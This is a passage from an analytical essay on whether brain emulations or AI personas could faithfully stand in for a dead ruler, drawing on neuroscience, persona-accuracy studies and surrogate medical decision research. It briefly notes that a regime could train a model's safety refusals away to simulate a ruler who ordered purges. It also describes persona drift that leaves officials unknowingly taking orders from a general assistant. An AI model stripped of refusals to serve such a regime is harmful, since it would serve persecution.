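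In one experiment on worms, researchers used light to activate neurons in the head and recorded which others responded, measuring 23,433 pairs. Signals often didn't travel as the wiring map predicted, because neurons also release chemicals that reach cells they have no synapse with. Mouse brains contain at least 500 different peptides (small protein-like molecules), many of which act as signals. Scientists can track only a few of them in a living brain, and electron microscope images show very little of this chemistry.

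The strength of each synapse matters too. A 2021 study of mouse cortex found that a synapse's size, which is visible in the images, reliably predicts its strength. Other properties, such as how readily each cell fires, are harder to infer. Researchers can adjust a model's settings until its activity matches recordings, but quite different settings may match equally well and then give different results in a new situation. This is a serious problem for emulating a ruler, because the copy's purpose is to deal with new situations.

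A map also shows the brain at only one moment. As people learn, their synapses strengthen, weaken, appear and disappear. An emulation would also need the rules for these changes. Without them, an emulated ruler might remember a war from forty years ago but forget this morning's briefing. Scientists have little data on these rules, even in small animals.

It is unclear how much of this biology an emulation must include. *Biostasis* describes a dispute over whether an emulation only has to reproduce what each relevant part of the brain does with its inputs, or whether its hardware must also have the same physical interactions as a brain. Much of that dispute concerns whether the emulation would have experiences, so a regime that only wanted the ruler's decisions might accept an emulation that includes less of the biology.

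### Tests on flies, fish and mice

The most impressive results so far come from the fly. In 2024 Philip Shiu and colleagues built a model of more than 127,000 neurons from the connectome. They treated each neuron as a simple unit that adds up its inputs and fires at a threshold. They adjusted only one number, the overall strength of the synapses, so that sugar-sensing neurons activated a feeding neuron about as strongly as in a real fly. They compared 164 of the model's predictions about feeding and grooming with experiments on real flies, and 91 percent were correct.

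This shows that wiring carries a lot of information about behaviour. But the model left out most chemical signalling, and its neurons didn't fire until a stimulus reached them. In March 2026 a San Francisco company, Eon Systems, connected a replica of 139,255 fly neurons to a simulated body, which walked, turned and groomed its antennae. Nexithon Technologies' *The Fly in the Machine* (2026) notes that this fly can't form memories, because its synapses never change. The article's summary gives the fly's "behavior accuracy" as 91 percent, but that figure seems to come from Shiu's earlier tests, which did not involve a body.

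After the male fly's connectome came out in September, people outside neuroscience began using it. Pinheiro (2026), in *The Fruit Fly Brain That Woke Up in Minecraft*, describes versions in video games, trading bots and web browsers within weeks, and stresses that this is not mind uploading. The Chinese technology outlet 新智元 reports in *果蝇版黑客帝国来了！* (2026) that a master's student using GPT-6 got a fly brain flying in Minecraft in two days. AI makes it faster to write software around a connectome. But *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* names the lack of experimental data as the main barrier, ahead of hardware and algorithms, and putting a fly brain in Minecraft doesn't produce any of that data.

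All flies feed and groom, but individual flies also have their own habits, such as a tendency to turn left. These habits can last for days and differ even between genetically identical flies. A model of a ruler would have to capture what made that person different from everyone else, which is much harder than getting a model of a typical fly to groom.

Research on zebrafish larvae hints at how hard it would be to emulate a ruler's brain. In the ZAPBench project, scientists recorded more than 70,000 neurons in one larva for about two hours while showing it moving patterns and flashes of light. They then imaged the same brain so they could compare its activity with its wiring. An AI model trained on the recordings predicted the next moment of activity better than activity further ahead, and adding data from two other fish did not improve its predictions. This is only one early attempt, but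 the result matters because engineers couldn't record most of a ruler's brain and would depend on learning from other people's.

Computer models of the mouse brain cover parts of it. In 2020 scientists at the Allen Institute, a research centre in Seattle, modelled about 230,000 neurons of the visual cortex and tuned the connections until the neurons fired at realistic rates. The model reproduced several known responses to moving stripes, and later experiments confirmed some of its predictions about wiring. But when another team compared its output with a different kind of electrical measurement in 2023, the results did not match until the team changed the connection strengths and added feedback from other areas. The Allen Institute's *One of world's most detailed virtual brain simulations* describes a more recent simulation of a whole mouse cortex in its resting state, run on the Japanese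 supercomputer Fugaku. The simulation is a feat of computing, but activity at rest is little evidence of whether the model would behave like a mouse.

### Running the emulation and giving it a body

Computers can already run crude models with as many neurons as a human brain. In 2024, researchers at Fudan University in China simulated 86 billion neurons on about 14,000 GPUs, the chips that run most AI. They had no human connectome (a map of the connections between neurons), so they guessed the wiring from brain scans about a million times coarser than a cell. The simulation covered about five minutes of brain time and ran up to 120 times slower than a real brain, so simulating one hour could take up to five days.

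A more realistic model would need more computing power, but nobody knows how much, because nobody knows which details matter. The *State of Brain Emulation Report* estimates that a model with somewhat more detailed neurons would need one of the largest AI computing clusters, similar to xAI's Colossus. The main difficulty would be moving data between chips quickly enough. This estimate leaves out long-term learning, so the emulated ruler still couldn't form lasting memories.

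The emulation would also need some kind of body. Brains work badly when cut off from the senses, and hormones from the rest of the body affect moods and drives. People can lose limbs, organs or hearing and keep their memories and personality, so a ruler might need only a simple virtual body with simulated hormones. Whoever set the hormone levels could presumably influence the ruler's temper. Hearing and speech would matter most for giving orders. In one study of five patients, the activity of 272 neurons revealed the structure of words before the patients spoke them, which suggests that software might one day turn an emulation's intended speech into sound.

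### When might it happen?

In the 2024 survey, the median neuroscientist gave a 50 percent chance that someone would emulate a roundworm by about 2045, a mouse by 2065 and a human by 2125. For a human emulation, the median estimates were a 10 percent chance by 2075 and 90 percent by 2200.

Schons is more optimistic. He thinks the first emulations of simple animals such as flies or fish larvae could arrive within years, and finds it plausible that readers of his essay will live to see a human brain running on a computer, probably in the next few decades. The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* also describes such a simulation as "likely a few decades away". These forecasts are not independent, because a scientist from the institute worked with Schons on the *State of Brain Emulation Report*.

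Optimists point mainly to the falling cost of mapping. The survey's respondents answered before PATHFINDER, so some of them might now give earlier dates. The field is also tiny, with fewer than 500 people working directly on brain emulation by the *State of Brain Emulation Report*'s estimate, so a government that spent tens of billions of dollars on it could speed up progress a great deal. AI systems that did most of the research could speed it up even more, which is why Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman think emulation could come soon after AGI.

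But cheaper mapping doesn't reveal how each cell behaves. The *State of Brain Emulation Report* proposes learning how structure relates to activity in small animals, where scientists can measure both, and then applying this to mammals. Nobody has yet shown that this works on a whole brain. A Stanford initiative aims instead to train a "digital twin" of the human brain on data that scientists plan to collect over five years. The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026) reports doubts about its feasibility and usefulness. Even if the initiative succeeds, its model could match brain data without working the way a brain does, so it might not be an emulation in Sandberg and Bostrom's sense.

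### From the deathbed to the emulation

The median neuroscientist sees a 10 percent chance of a human brain emulation by 2075, when a ruler who is 74 today would be 123. Unless progress is much faster than that, today's older rulers could be emulated only from preserved brains.

How well a ruler's brain was preserved would depend on how the ruler died. In the laboratory, scientists pump the fixing chemicals through an animal's brain as they kill it, so there is little time for decay. A ruler who wanted equally good preservation would have to choose a day to die, and most would presumably keep postponing it. The ruler would also have to authorise a medical team to kill them, which would help anyone planning a coup.

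A ruler who waited for a natural death might have a damaged brain by the time it could be preserved. Dementia destroys synapses over years, and a stroke can kill a large area within hours. Stalin died of a stroke in 1953, several days after his staff found him on the floor. An assassin might shoot the ruler in the head, and a plane crash could leave nothing to preserve. Even after a peaceful death, the brain would deteriorate until technicians reached it. Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues did not ask about such cases, but suggest that a later study examine preservation under realistic conditions.

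The regime would then have to decide when to scan. Before the scan, there would be only one brain, which a fire, a power struggle or a disloyal guard could destroy. Scanning would turn it into data that the regime could copy and store in many places, but would destroy the original. If scientists later found that an emulation needed some molecule that the microscopes had missed, they could not scan the brain again. Waiting for better microscopes would avoid this mistake but leave the brain at risk for longer.

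The regime would also have to last. Based on Kendall-Taylor and Frantz's figures, about 3.3 percent of surviving regimes fell each year between the first and fifth years after an autocrat's natural death. If that rate continued, about a third of regimes would last 30 years after the death, and about 3 percent would last a century. This is a rough extrapolation, and regimes that survive for decades may be more stable than average. Even if a regime lasted, its new leaders would have to pay for the emulation and then hand over power to it.

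Someone else would have to govern for all of that time. A copy that could start governing as soon as the ruler died would have to be a kind that engineers could build and test while the ruler was still alive.

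## How closely can an AI persona reproduce one person?

A regime could build an AI persona while the ruler was alive and ask the ruler to correct its answers. Researchers have built personas of a philosopher, members of the US Congress and thousands of survey volunteers, and compared them with what the real people wrote, said or chose.

A persona can resemble someone by sounding like them, stating their opinions or making the decisions they would make, and it may do one of these well and another badly. A comedian may do a perfect impression of a president without knowing which bills the president will veto, and a chief of staff who can't do the impression may know exactly which ones. A persona meant to govern would mostly need the chief of staff's ability to predict the ruler's decisions.

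### How engineers build a persona

Most personas keep the information about the person in the context, which is the text a model receives before it writes each reply. The information can be a one-line instruction or hundreds of pages. *Twin-2K-500* (Toubia, Gui and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 2,058 Americans, put most of each person's answers into the context, and then had the model answer further questions as that person. The text about the person is easy to inspect and update, and removing it leaves an ordinary chatbot.

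If a ruler's papers are too long to fit in the model's context window, retrieval software turns each document into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. It does the same with the question, then gives the model only the documents whose numbers are closest to the question's. If the search misses the one letter in which the ruler reversed a position, the persona will answer as though the ruler never wrote it.

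Fine-tuning a model on a person's writing stores information about them in its weights, so it can imitate them without long instructions. But most of the words in a letter reflect how its author writes, and only a few show what the author decided. A model can therefore get much better at predicting the words just by picking up the style. For example, *Where Do Test-Time Scaling and Training Fall Short in Individual Stance Prediction?* (2026) reports that training on people's responses made models better at imitating their text but worse at predicting their positions.

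Engineers can use a long interview as material in any of these ways. Spitale and Germani (2025) write in *The Making of Digital Ghosts* that personas of the dead usually rely on emails, messages, social media posts and recordings, which people made for other purposes. An interviewer can ask about subjects the person never wrote about. For *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) had an AI interviewer talk to 1,052 US adults for about two hours each. It asked for their life stories and their views on society, and improvised follow-up questions. The transcripts average about 6,500 words.

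### Sounding like the person

For *Creating a Large Language Model of a Philosopher* (2023), Eric Schwitzgebel and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, on the works of the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who was alive and willing to help. They asked Dennett and the model ten philosophical questions, and collected four answers to each from the model without selecting for quality. Twenty-five experts on Dennett's work then tried to pick his answer from the five. They were right 51 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent for random guessing and the 80 percent the researchers had expected. On two questions, the experts chose one particular answer from the model more often than Dennett's.

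GPT-3 is very weak by today's standards, so a current model would probably fool the experts more often. But an answer can fool an expert by sounding like something Dennett might have written, even if Dennett would have rejected it. Dennett was also an unusually good subject because he spent five decades explaining his reasoning in print under his own name, which few rulers have done.

Politicians' social media posts are easier to imitate. In *Toward a digital twin of U.S. Congress*, Helm, Chen and colleagues (2025) used over 3 million posts from official congressional accounts. They told a small language model which member to imitate and gave it the first 20 characters of a real post, along with the member's most similar earlier post. The model completed the text, and a simple statistical program then tried to tell the generated posts from real ones. For 16 of the 100 members tested, the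 program did no better than it did at separating two batches of real posts. The prompts gave the model a lot of help, though, and congressional staff write many of the posts, so the model may have learned to imitate the staff's writing rather than the member's.

### Stating the person's opinions

Opinions are easier to score than style because researchers can ask the real person. Park and colleagues had their volunteers answer the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes to subjects such as politics, religion and family, and answer it again two weeks later. The volunteers gave the same answer only 79.5 percent of the time. The researchers removed questions that overlapped too closely with the interview, then had the personas predict the answers to the rest.

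The 2024 version of the study became known for finding that the personas were 85 percent as accurate as the people themselves. The revised version uses Claude Opus 5.5, a much newer model from Anthropic. The table gives its results on 150 questions. The right-hand column divides each score by 79.5 percent to put it in the same form as the 85 percent figure.

| Method of prediction | Correct answers | As a share of people's own consistency |
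| --- | --- | --- |
| Random guessing | 35.0% | 44% |
| Always the most common answer | 59.3% | 75% |
| Persona from age, sex, politics and similar facts | 60.4% | 76% |
| Persona from the interview | 69.4% | 87% |
| Persona from the interview and other survey answers | 72.8% | 92% |
| Fine-tuned model with the same material | 75.2% | 95% |
| The same person two weeks later | 79.5% | 100% |

The interview clearly helped. A persona built instead from a short paragraph that people wrote about themselves scored 59.7 percent, about the same as always choosing the most common answer. The best score came from a smaller model that engineers had also trained on other participants' answers to the same questions. Without that training, it scored 69.0 percent. A regime could not train a ruler's persona this way, because there is no large group of other heads of state who have answered the same questions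 about, for example, the same border.

Toubia and colleagues similarly found that their personas, which they call digital twins, were 88 percent as accurate as people repeating their own answers. The twins scored 71.7 percent on questions the model had not seen, compared with 81.7 percent for the people and 59.2 percent for random guessing.

Toubia and colleagues did not compare the twins with personas that knew less about each person. *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) made that comparison and found little difference in accuracy. It covered 19 new studies of the same volunteers, with 164 measured outcomes on matters such as hiring by algorithm and the sharing of misinformation. The twins, which drew on over 500 answers from each person, had an average accuracy of 0.748. Personas that had only demographic facts scored 0.746, and the plain model, with no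 information about the person, scored 0.734. *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026) describes a later analysis of the same twins, in which accuracy was 0.765 with demographics alone and 0.757 when 500 of the person's own answers were added.

Peng and colleagues also calculated correlations, which show whether people who gave higher answers than others had twins that did the same. A correlation of 1 would be a perfect match, and 0 would mean no relationship. The average was 0.20, compared with 0.15 for demographics alone, so the personal data helped only slightly to tell people apart.

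### Why the scores disagree

A persona can be 88 percent as accurate as the person and still capture hardly anything about them, partly because its accuracy is divided by the person's self-consistency. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) explains that a normalised score of 1.0 means the persona matches a person's answers as well as the person does when asked again two weeks later. Dividing this way is a fair allowance for human inconsistency, but it raises every score, including those of methods that use no information about the person.

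Suppose someone answers 100 yes-or-no questions. On 80 of them the person agrees with most people, and on the other 20 the person doesn't.

| | Correct on the 80 ordinary answers | Correct on the 20 unusual answers | Total | Normalised |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Always the majority's answer | 80 | 0 | 80% | 89% |
| A persona with some personal information | 78 | 6 | 84% | 93% |
| The same person two weeks later | 74 | 16 | 90% | 100% |

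Always giving the majority's answer would score 89 percent while getting every unusual answer wrong. The persona scored 93 percent even though it missed 14 of the 20 answers that set this person apart. Those 20 answers are the reason to copy a ruler, since any competent official could supply the other 80.

The way researchers mark answers can raise scores further. Toubia and Peng gave partial credit on questions with a scale. If a person answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and the twin answers 6, the twin's accuracy is 0.833. Someone who always answers 4, the midpoint, scores at least 0.5 on every such question. Random guessing scored 0.629 in the 19 new studies, so a score of 0.748 is only 0.119 higher than guessing.

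Ahn, Mao and Lee (2026), in *Item-Mean Surrogates*, checked how much of the published accuracy comes from predicting the average person. They reanalysed four public datasets, including both sets of twins. In all four, predicting the average of the other participants' answers beat the language model, by 1.1 to 2.9 points out of 100. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026), which examined predicting personality from people's writing, similarly concluded that a low average error isn't evidence that a model has captured the individual.

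A persona can't predict how someone differs from the average if those differences are random. Ahn and colleagues tested this with volunteers who had answered the same questions twice, about four weeks apart. About 61 percent of the variation in how people differed from the average persisted, so most of it was not random. Nearly all of this lasting variation concerned particular questions (someone may like jazz more than most people do but dislike coriander) rather than a tendency to give higher or lower answers across the board. The personas captured about a tenth of these lasting, question-specific differences, while the person's own earlier answers to the same questions captured 58 percent.

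The one encouraging exception was a set of ten questions about government policies, on which the personas captured roughly a quarter of these differences. They captured almost none on the other questions. This matters because a ruler's persona would be used to decide policy. Political views tend to go together, so a model given someone's party and a few of their positions can predict others. But if a ruler's views reliably matched their party's, there would be little need for a persona, because the party could work out the answers itself.

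The new results from Park and colleagues are better than these. Their best persona without fine-tuning beat guessing the most common answer by 13.5 points, two-thirds of the distance from that baseline to people's own consistency. They also repeated one of Peng's tests. A persona based on demographics agreed with a generic persona 75 percent of the time and with the real person 61 percent of the time. With the interview and survey answers, it agreed with the real person 73 percent of the time and with the generic persona 64 percent.

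A newer model probably explains some of this improvement, but the questions also matter. The interviews directly answered about one in ten survey questions and gave some basis for inferring the answers to roughly another four in ten, whereas Peng's studies often used material unlike anything in the volunteers' files. Using the file better also helps. In *From Survey Histories to Interpretable Digital Twins* (2026), a system that learned which past answers are relevant to which kinds of question got 62 percent of answers exactly right, up from 57 percent when the model had the whole survey transcript. So a good persona in 2026 can capture a fair amount of what is individual in someone's opinions, provided the record covers something close to the question.

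### Making the person's decisions

Park's volunteers also played five games for real money, with choices such as how much to share with a stranger or whether to cooperate with one. The long interviews did not help predict these choices. On a scale from 0 to 1, personas with the interview and survey answers were off by 0.29 on average, and those with only demographics by 0.27. Predicting the average choice for everyone gave an error of 0.28, and people differed from their own earlier choices by 0.21. Fine-tuned models came closer, at about 0.24, but did so by giving nearly everyone the same answer.

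The personas tended more than the people did to choose whatever would earn the most money. Park and colleagues suggest that interviews may show what values people express but not how they act on them when money or reputation is at stake. These are small games between strangers, and a ruler's choices are different in almost every way. Still, if a frank two-hour interview can't predict whether someone will share a few dollars, it is hard to be confident that one could predict whether a ruler will back down in a crisis.

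Toubia's twins were also more sensible than their human counterparts. One question described a flu that kills 10 percent of the people who catch it, and a vaccine that prevents it but kills 5 percent of those who take it. About 45 percent of people refused the vaccine, but only 4 percent of the twins did. When the survey asked how many African countries belong to the United Nations, nearly all the twins correctly answered 54, whether or not their counterparts knew. A ruler's mistakes and blind spots are part of how that ruler decides, so a persona without them might govern better but would be a less faithful copy.

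Helm and colleagues' work on Congress is the closest thing to a test on political decisions. For each of 13 bills, they wrote 20 questions and had every member's persona answer them as posts. They mapped the members by how similar their personas' answers were, then predicted each member's vote from the votes of the nearest neighbours. The median accuracy was 87 percent, against 62 percent when they used only the members' old posts.

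On some bills, the method did worse than assuming that everyone votes with their party. Helm and colleagues suggest that members who know they are going to lose may vote with the party out of loyalty, whatever they think of the bill. Even a perfect model of their opinions would get such votes wrong. The method also needs to know how other members voted on the same bill. A ruler decides alone, or at least casts the only vote that counts, so there would be no comparable votes to use.

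### What a ruler leaves behind

Rulers leave far more material than survey volunteers do. A leader who governs for thirty years may leave thousands of speeches, interviews and decrees, but much of this will be other people's work. Ted Sorensen drafted many of John F. Kennedy's best-known speeches, and a model fine-tuned on them would learn much of Sorensen's style. Kennedy approved the words, so they are some evidence of his positions, but they are weaker evidence of how he would have reasoned on his own.

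Other parts of the record are deliberately misleading. In September 1938 Hitler told an audience in Berlin that the Sudetenland was his last territorial demand in Europe. Less than six months later, his troops were in Prague. A persona built on the assumption that the speech was sincere would have predicted that he would stop at the Sudetenland. Engineers could mark false statements if they could identify them, but subordinates who know which of a ruler's promises were lies may not want to write it down. Televised cabinet meetings are often misleading too, because the ruler may have settled everything beforehand.

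A ruler's records contain the least information about how the ruler made decisions, which is what a copy would need most. A decree shows what the ruler chose, but usually not which options the ruler turned down or why. Many important orders are spoken, sometimes so that the ruler can deny them later. Some decisions with the ruler's signature were made by an aide, and the ruler may not have read them.

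Governments already try to model foreign rulers. *CIA's chatbot stands in for world leaders* (2025), a New York Times story in The Star, describes a tool that lets CIA analysts talk to virtual versions of foreign presidents and prime ministers. The agency's profiles of leaders draw on public information and intelligence from spies. The article gives no figures for how accurate the chatbot's predictions are. A ruler's own government would have better access than foreign spies and could open its secret archives to the engineers.

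Engineers could use archives to compare the ruler's public and private statements and learn when to discount the public ones. They would also find past decisions on similar matters. Ahn and colleagues got 58 percent from people's earlier answers, which suggests that these decisions would be much more useful than a general portrait of the ruler's character. But officials write minutes with their readers in mind, and a nervous official may leave out whatever would embarrass the ruler.

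A ruler could avoid relying on minute-takers by recording everything. Richard Nixon came close to this between 1971 and 1973, when hidden microphones in the White House and elsewhere taped about 3,700 hours of his conversations. The tapes are an unusually rich source on how a president reasoned in private. They also led to his resignation, which would put other rulers off. Whoever guarded a dictator's recordings could use them to blackmail or overthrow the regime. Most of Nixon's visitors didn't know they were being taped, but people who do know tend to choose their words carefully.

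More hours of recording may not add much. When Park and colleagues randomly removed 80 percent of each interview, accuracy fell only from 69.4 to 67.1 percent. That result concerns ordinary survey questions, and a recording of one war council could be more useful than recordings of a year of routine meetings. Still, the result suggests that a ruler would do better to choose what to record than to record everything. After each major decision, the ruler could spend ten minutes explaining which options they considered and why they chose as they did.

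The engineers could keep some of these decisions out of the persona's material and use them as a test. That would measure fidelity on the ruler's own decisions, which none of the published studies can do. The measurement would be rough, because if the persona matched the ruler on 80 of 100 decisions, its true rate of agreement could plausibly be from about 71 to 87 percent. Few of the 100 would concern war or the succession, so the test would be least informative about the most serious cases. It also couldn't cover decisions about a world that had changed since the ruler died.

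All of this assumes that the ruler is honest with the engineers. Park's volunteers had little reason to lie to an AI interviewer. A ruler might want to hide which allies are expendable, or to appear wiser and more consistent to posterity. The persona would then copy the image the ruler presented in the interviews rather than the person who governed.

### The pull of the base model

Peng and colleagues measured how strongly the base model (the general model that a persona runs on) influences the persona's answers. The twins' answers were closer to the base model's than to the real people's, with average differences of 0.175 and 0.252 on a scale from 0 to 1. The twins' answers also correlated less with people's on questions where one answer would make the person look good, apparently because the twins tended to choose that answer. In the Twin-2K-500 survey, about 45 percent of people supported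 increasing deportations, while 74 percent of the twins opposed it. Park's newer personas show almost no political slant, so better models and richer records can correct some of these distortions, at least for ordinary Americans.

A ruler is further from the average than most survey volunteers, and may hold views that AI companies train their models not to express. Even when simulating members of Congress, Helm and colleagues had to discard posts that the model refused to write, for example because it would not defame or harass anyone. The model refused nothing for most members, but in the worst case they discarded 95 of 100 posts. A model simulating a dictator who favored purges would presumably refuse more often. A regime that held the model's weights could train the refusals away, but the model would still have to predict whether that ruler would have ordered a particular purge.

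The base model's influence can also grow during a conversation. Researchers call this persona drift, although the weights don't change and a new conversation starts with the persona intact. In *Persistent Personas?*, Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues (2025) had seven models play eight fictional characters in conversations of over 100 rounds. The characters' knowledge, style and personality all faded, and the answers became more like those the same model gave without a character to play. This happened faster when users gave the model practical tasks, which make up most of governing, than when they asked the character about itself. The characters also became more likely to refuse harmful requests over time, so a persona of a ruthless ruler might grow milder during a long meeting.

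*Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) cites earlier research suggesting that a persona may drift because its instructions make up a shrinking share of the context as the conversation grows. That research found significant change within eight rounds. But *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) reports that the experiment used Llama 2, a model from 2023, talking to itself.

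*ContextEcho* (2026) tested 23 newer models in long coding sessions to see whether they kept the assistant manner their developers had designed. Some drifted almost at once, others after dozens of steps, and one hardly at all. A single reminder largely restored the intended manner. The subject of conversation also matters. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) used measurements from inside a model to track how far it moved from its usual assistant character over conversations of up to 15 turns. The model stayed close to that character when discussing coding or writing, but moved well away from it when discussing users' emotional problems or whether AI is conscious of itself.

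Reminding a model of its persona works only if the software sends it the reminder. *The Persona Is Still There, but Who Is Speaking?* (Fraile Navarro, 2026) investigated an AI agent named Paul, which ran on Claude Opus 4.5 and had begun to refer to Paul as somebody else. The software was sending the description of Paul only at the start of each session, so later turns included the whole conversation but not the description. When Fraile Navarro recreated this fault, with automated check-ins before the first human message, 37 of 40 sessions went wrong, compared with none of 46 when the software sent the description on every turn.

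The fault was easy to fix but could be hard to notice. Some of the faulty agents went back to chatting normally after the user corrected them, but when Fraile Navarro asked 18 of those agents who was talking, only one still answered as Paul. Most of the others identified themselves as Claude. An official taking orders from a ruler's persona would have no reason to ask that question. If the persona had lapsed, the official might go on receiving fluent, well-informed orders from a general-purpose assistant.

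## Could a copy decide questions the ruler never faced?

Even a persona that always stayed in character would eventually get a question that the ruler's records don't answer. Officials can look up what the ruler decided about familiar matters, so they would need the copy mainly for new ones. New questions are also the hardest to get right, because any list of past decisions fits many different rules, and those rules can give opposite answers when the facts change.

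### Two models of the same ruler

Suppose the ruler whose northern border river moved after a flood had dealt with four territorial disputes while alive, and engineers built two preference models from those disputes. Model A predicts that the ruler will fight whenever the neighbour has the weaker army, and Model B predicts a fight whenever the ruler's own people live on the disputed land.

| Dispute | Neighbour weaker? | Own people there? | Ruler's decision | Model A | Model B |
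| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Eastern valley | Yes | Yes | Fight | Fight | Fight |
| Fishing island | No | No | Give way | Give way | Give way |
| Mining town | Yes | Yes | Fight | Fight | Fight |
| Northern marsh | No | No | Give way | Give way | Give way |
| River strip, after the ruler's death | Yes | No | Unknown | Fight | Give way |

Both models match all four recorded decisions, so the record cannot show which one is right. They give different answers about the river strip because nobody lives on it and the neighbour's army has grown weak since the ruler died.

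More decisions of the same kind wouldn't show which rule the ruler followed. Two yes-or-no circumstances can combine in four ways, and a rule assigns "fight" or "give way" to each, so there are 2⁴, or 16, possible rules. The record covers two of the four combinations, which eliminates 12 rules and leaves four: model A, model B, fighting only if both circumstances hold, and fighting if either does. Two of these lead to war over the strip and two don't. A hundred more disputes in which weak neighbours and the ruler's own people always went together wouldn't eliminate any of the four, because they would cover the same two combinations.

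Ten yes-or-no circumstances can combine in 1,024 ways, far more than the number of crises in anyone's career. Real people don't follow arbitrary rules, so a model can make sensible guesses by preferring simple ones, and a persona can also draw on what it learned about people in general. But a particular ruler may not decide in simple or usual ways.

The ruler could narrow the gap while alive. Engineers could invent a dispute in which the neighbour is weak and the land is empty, and ask what the ruler would do. The answer would rule out either model A or model B. But the engineers have to know which circumstances to vary. If armies consist mostly of drones forty years later, it may matter a great deal whether the ruler gave way in the past to save soldiers' lives or to save money, and nobody may have thought to ask.

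### How well relatives predict patients' choices

This problem has been studied most in medicine. When a patient can no longer communicate, doctors in many countries ask a relative or other surrogate to choose as the patient would have chosen. *Paediatric Preference Prediction* separates the factual question of what the patient would have decided in the present circumstances from the moral claim that doctors should follow that decision. A ruler's copy would have to answer the same factual question about the ruler. The patient's choices and the ruler's are also both what *Words to Describe What I'm Feeling* (2025) calls "preference-sensitive", meaning that they depend on what the person values and not on anything a doctor can measure.

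Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler (2007), in *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?*, describe their 2006 review of 16 studies. The studies asked patients to make treatment decisions for imaginary situations, such as whether doctors should restart their heart if they had been in a coma for months after a stroke. A surrogate separately predicted each patient's answers. Across 151 scenarios and 2,595 patient-surrogate pairs, the surrogates were right about 68 percent of the time. Surrogates whom the patients had chosen did no better than the next of kin, and several studies found that doctors did worse.

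Talking about treatment beforehand didn't improve the predictions in that review either. *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia* gives a median accuracy of 71 percent, with a range from 33 to 100 percent, but it includes two studies from the 1990s in which discussion did seem to help. A ruler who explained past decisions to the engineers might make the copy more accurate, though the medical evidence is mixed.

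Shalowitz and colleagues also tried a crude rule that used no information about the individual. It predicted that everyone would want life-saving treatment if there was at least a 1 percent chance of recovering the ability to reason, remember and communicate, and that nobody would otherwise. On the scenarios where the two could be compared, which were probably easier than the rest, the rule was right 78.5 percent of the time and the surrogates 78.4 percent. The surrogates had often known the patient for decades, but they did no better than a rule based on what most Americans want.

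Surrogates do even worse when the question is unfamiliar. In *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers*, 200 pairs of patients and surrogates considered four treatment decisions after an imaginary stroke. Surrogates predicted the patient's choice between a standard clot-dissolving drug and no treatment correctly 96 percent of the time, but nearly everyone chose the drug. When the question was whether to join an adaptive trial, an experiment whose design changes as results come in, the study's overall average implies that surrogates were right only about 49 percent of the time. Kappa, a measure of agreement on which 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect, was 0.18 for the drug and −0.02 for the adaptive trial.

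The patients may have had no settled view of adaptive trials for a surrogate to predict. A ruler may likewise have had no view on a technology that appeared later. The ruler would have formed one by listening to advisers, reading reports and perhaps losing an argument, and different advisers might have led the ruler to a different view.

### Replacing the relatives with AI

*A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2024) proposed fine-tuning a language model on one patient's own material, which could include emails, medical records, answers about hypothetical treatments, and choices in games designed to force trade-offs. Earp and colleagues argued that a program built on population surveys works best on the situations in the surveys, while a language model is more likely to pick up the underlying structure of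 a person's preferences and apply it to other situations. A ruler's copy would also have to apply the ruler's preferences to new situations. But the claim about language models was a hypothesis, and apart from their own informal experiments, Earp and colleagues knew of no attempt to predict medical choices with such models.

Marchegiani (2026) argues in *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary* that the predictor fails in one of two ways. If the patient's papers contain evidence about the decision, the family and doctors can read it directly, with the date and context that fine-tuning strips away. If they don't, the model falls back on its general training while still sounding like the patient. She proposes a search tool that finds the patient's relevant statements, shows them word for word and leaves the decision to the family and doctors. For a dead ruler, the equivalent would be a well-organised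 archive, with living officials making the decisions.

Her division leaves out a lot of evidence that bears on a question without answering it. Someone who refused an operation, admired a friend's stoicism and hated depending on others has given clues about life support. A good biographer could combine them, and a language model might too. But the more indirect the clues, the more rules fit them, and the model's answers may sound equally sure whether they repeat a clear statement or rest on a long chain of guesses. Earp and colleagues acknowledged this danger and suggested having the model report its confidence. *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2026), a later reply to critics, adds that a model could cite the dated email behind a prediction, so that people could judge the email's relevance.

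Other critics they discuss worry that changing a question's wording or politeness can change a model's answer, or object that a prediction can never be certain. Earp and colleagues answer that testing can reduce the effect of wording, and that it is unreasonable to demand certainty from a machine when relatives can't offer it either. This is a good answer in medicine, where the patient can't decide and someone has to guess. But when a ruler has died, a living successor can make the decision, so no one has to guess what the ruler would have wanted.

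Researchers have now published several tests. Two of the critics, Georg Starke and Ralf Jox, later developed a prototype with colleagues. The prototype, described in *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (2025), used survey data from 1,811 people in Switzerland to predict whether a person would want resuscitation if their heart and breathing stopped. The best accuracy was 70.6 percent, and even a model that used only demographic data was more accurate than the people's own partners. However, the prototype had learned from other participants' answers to the same question, so the test didn't show whether it could predict answers to a new one.

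*Can Large Language Models Predict Patient Treatment Choices?*, by Cheng, Gonzalez and colleagues, tested GPT-4 on new combinations of familiar circumstances. The team generated 50 artificial patients from the answers of people who had had cancer, and asked each to choose between pairs of treatments that differed in survival, side effects and cost. After seeing 28 of a patient's choices, GPT-4 predicted the other 20 with about 70 percent accuracy. It did better when the two treatments were clearly different. In a separate experiment, accuracy rose from 53 percent with five examples to 64 percent with ten, and then levelled off.

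Examples don't always help this much. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025) gave language models 20 of a person's decisions about which patient should receive a kidney and found little or no improvement in predicting that person's other decisions. A small neural network trained on the same 20 decisions correctly predicted about 82 percent of choices when people had to pick one patient. So the examples contained useful information about the person that the language models did not use. Engineers might do better with a separate preference model for each common type of decision and a persona to explain the results.

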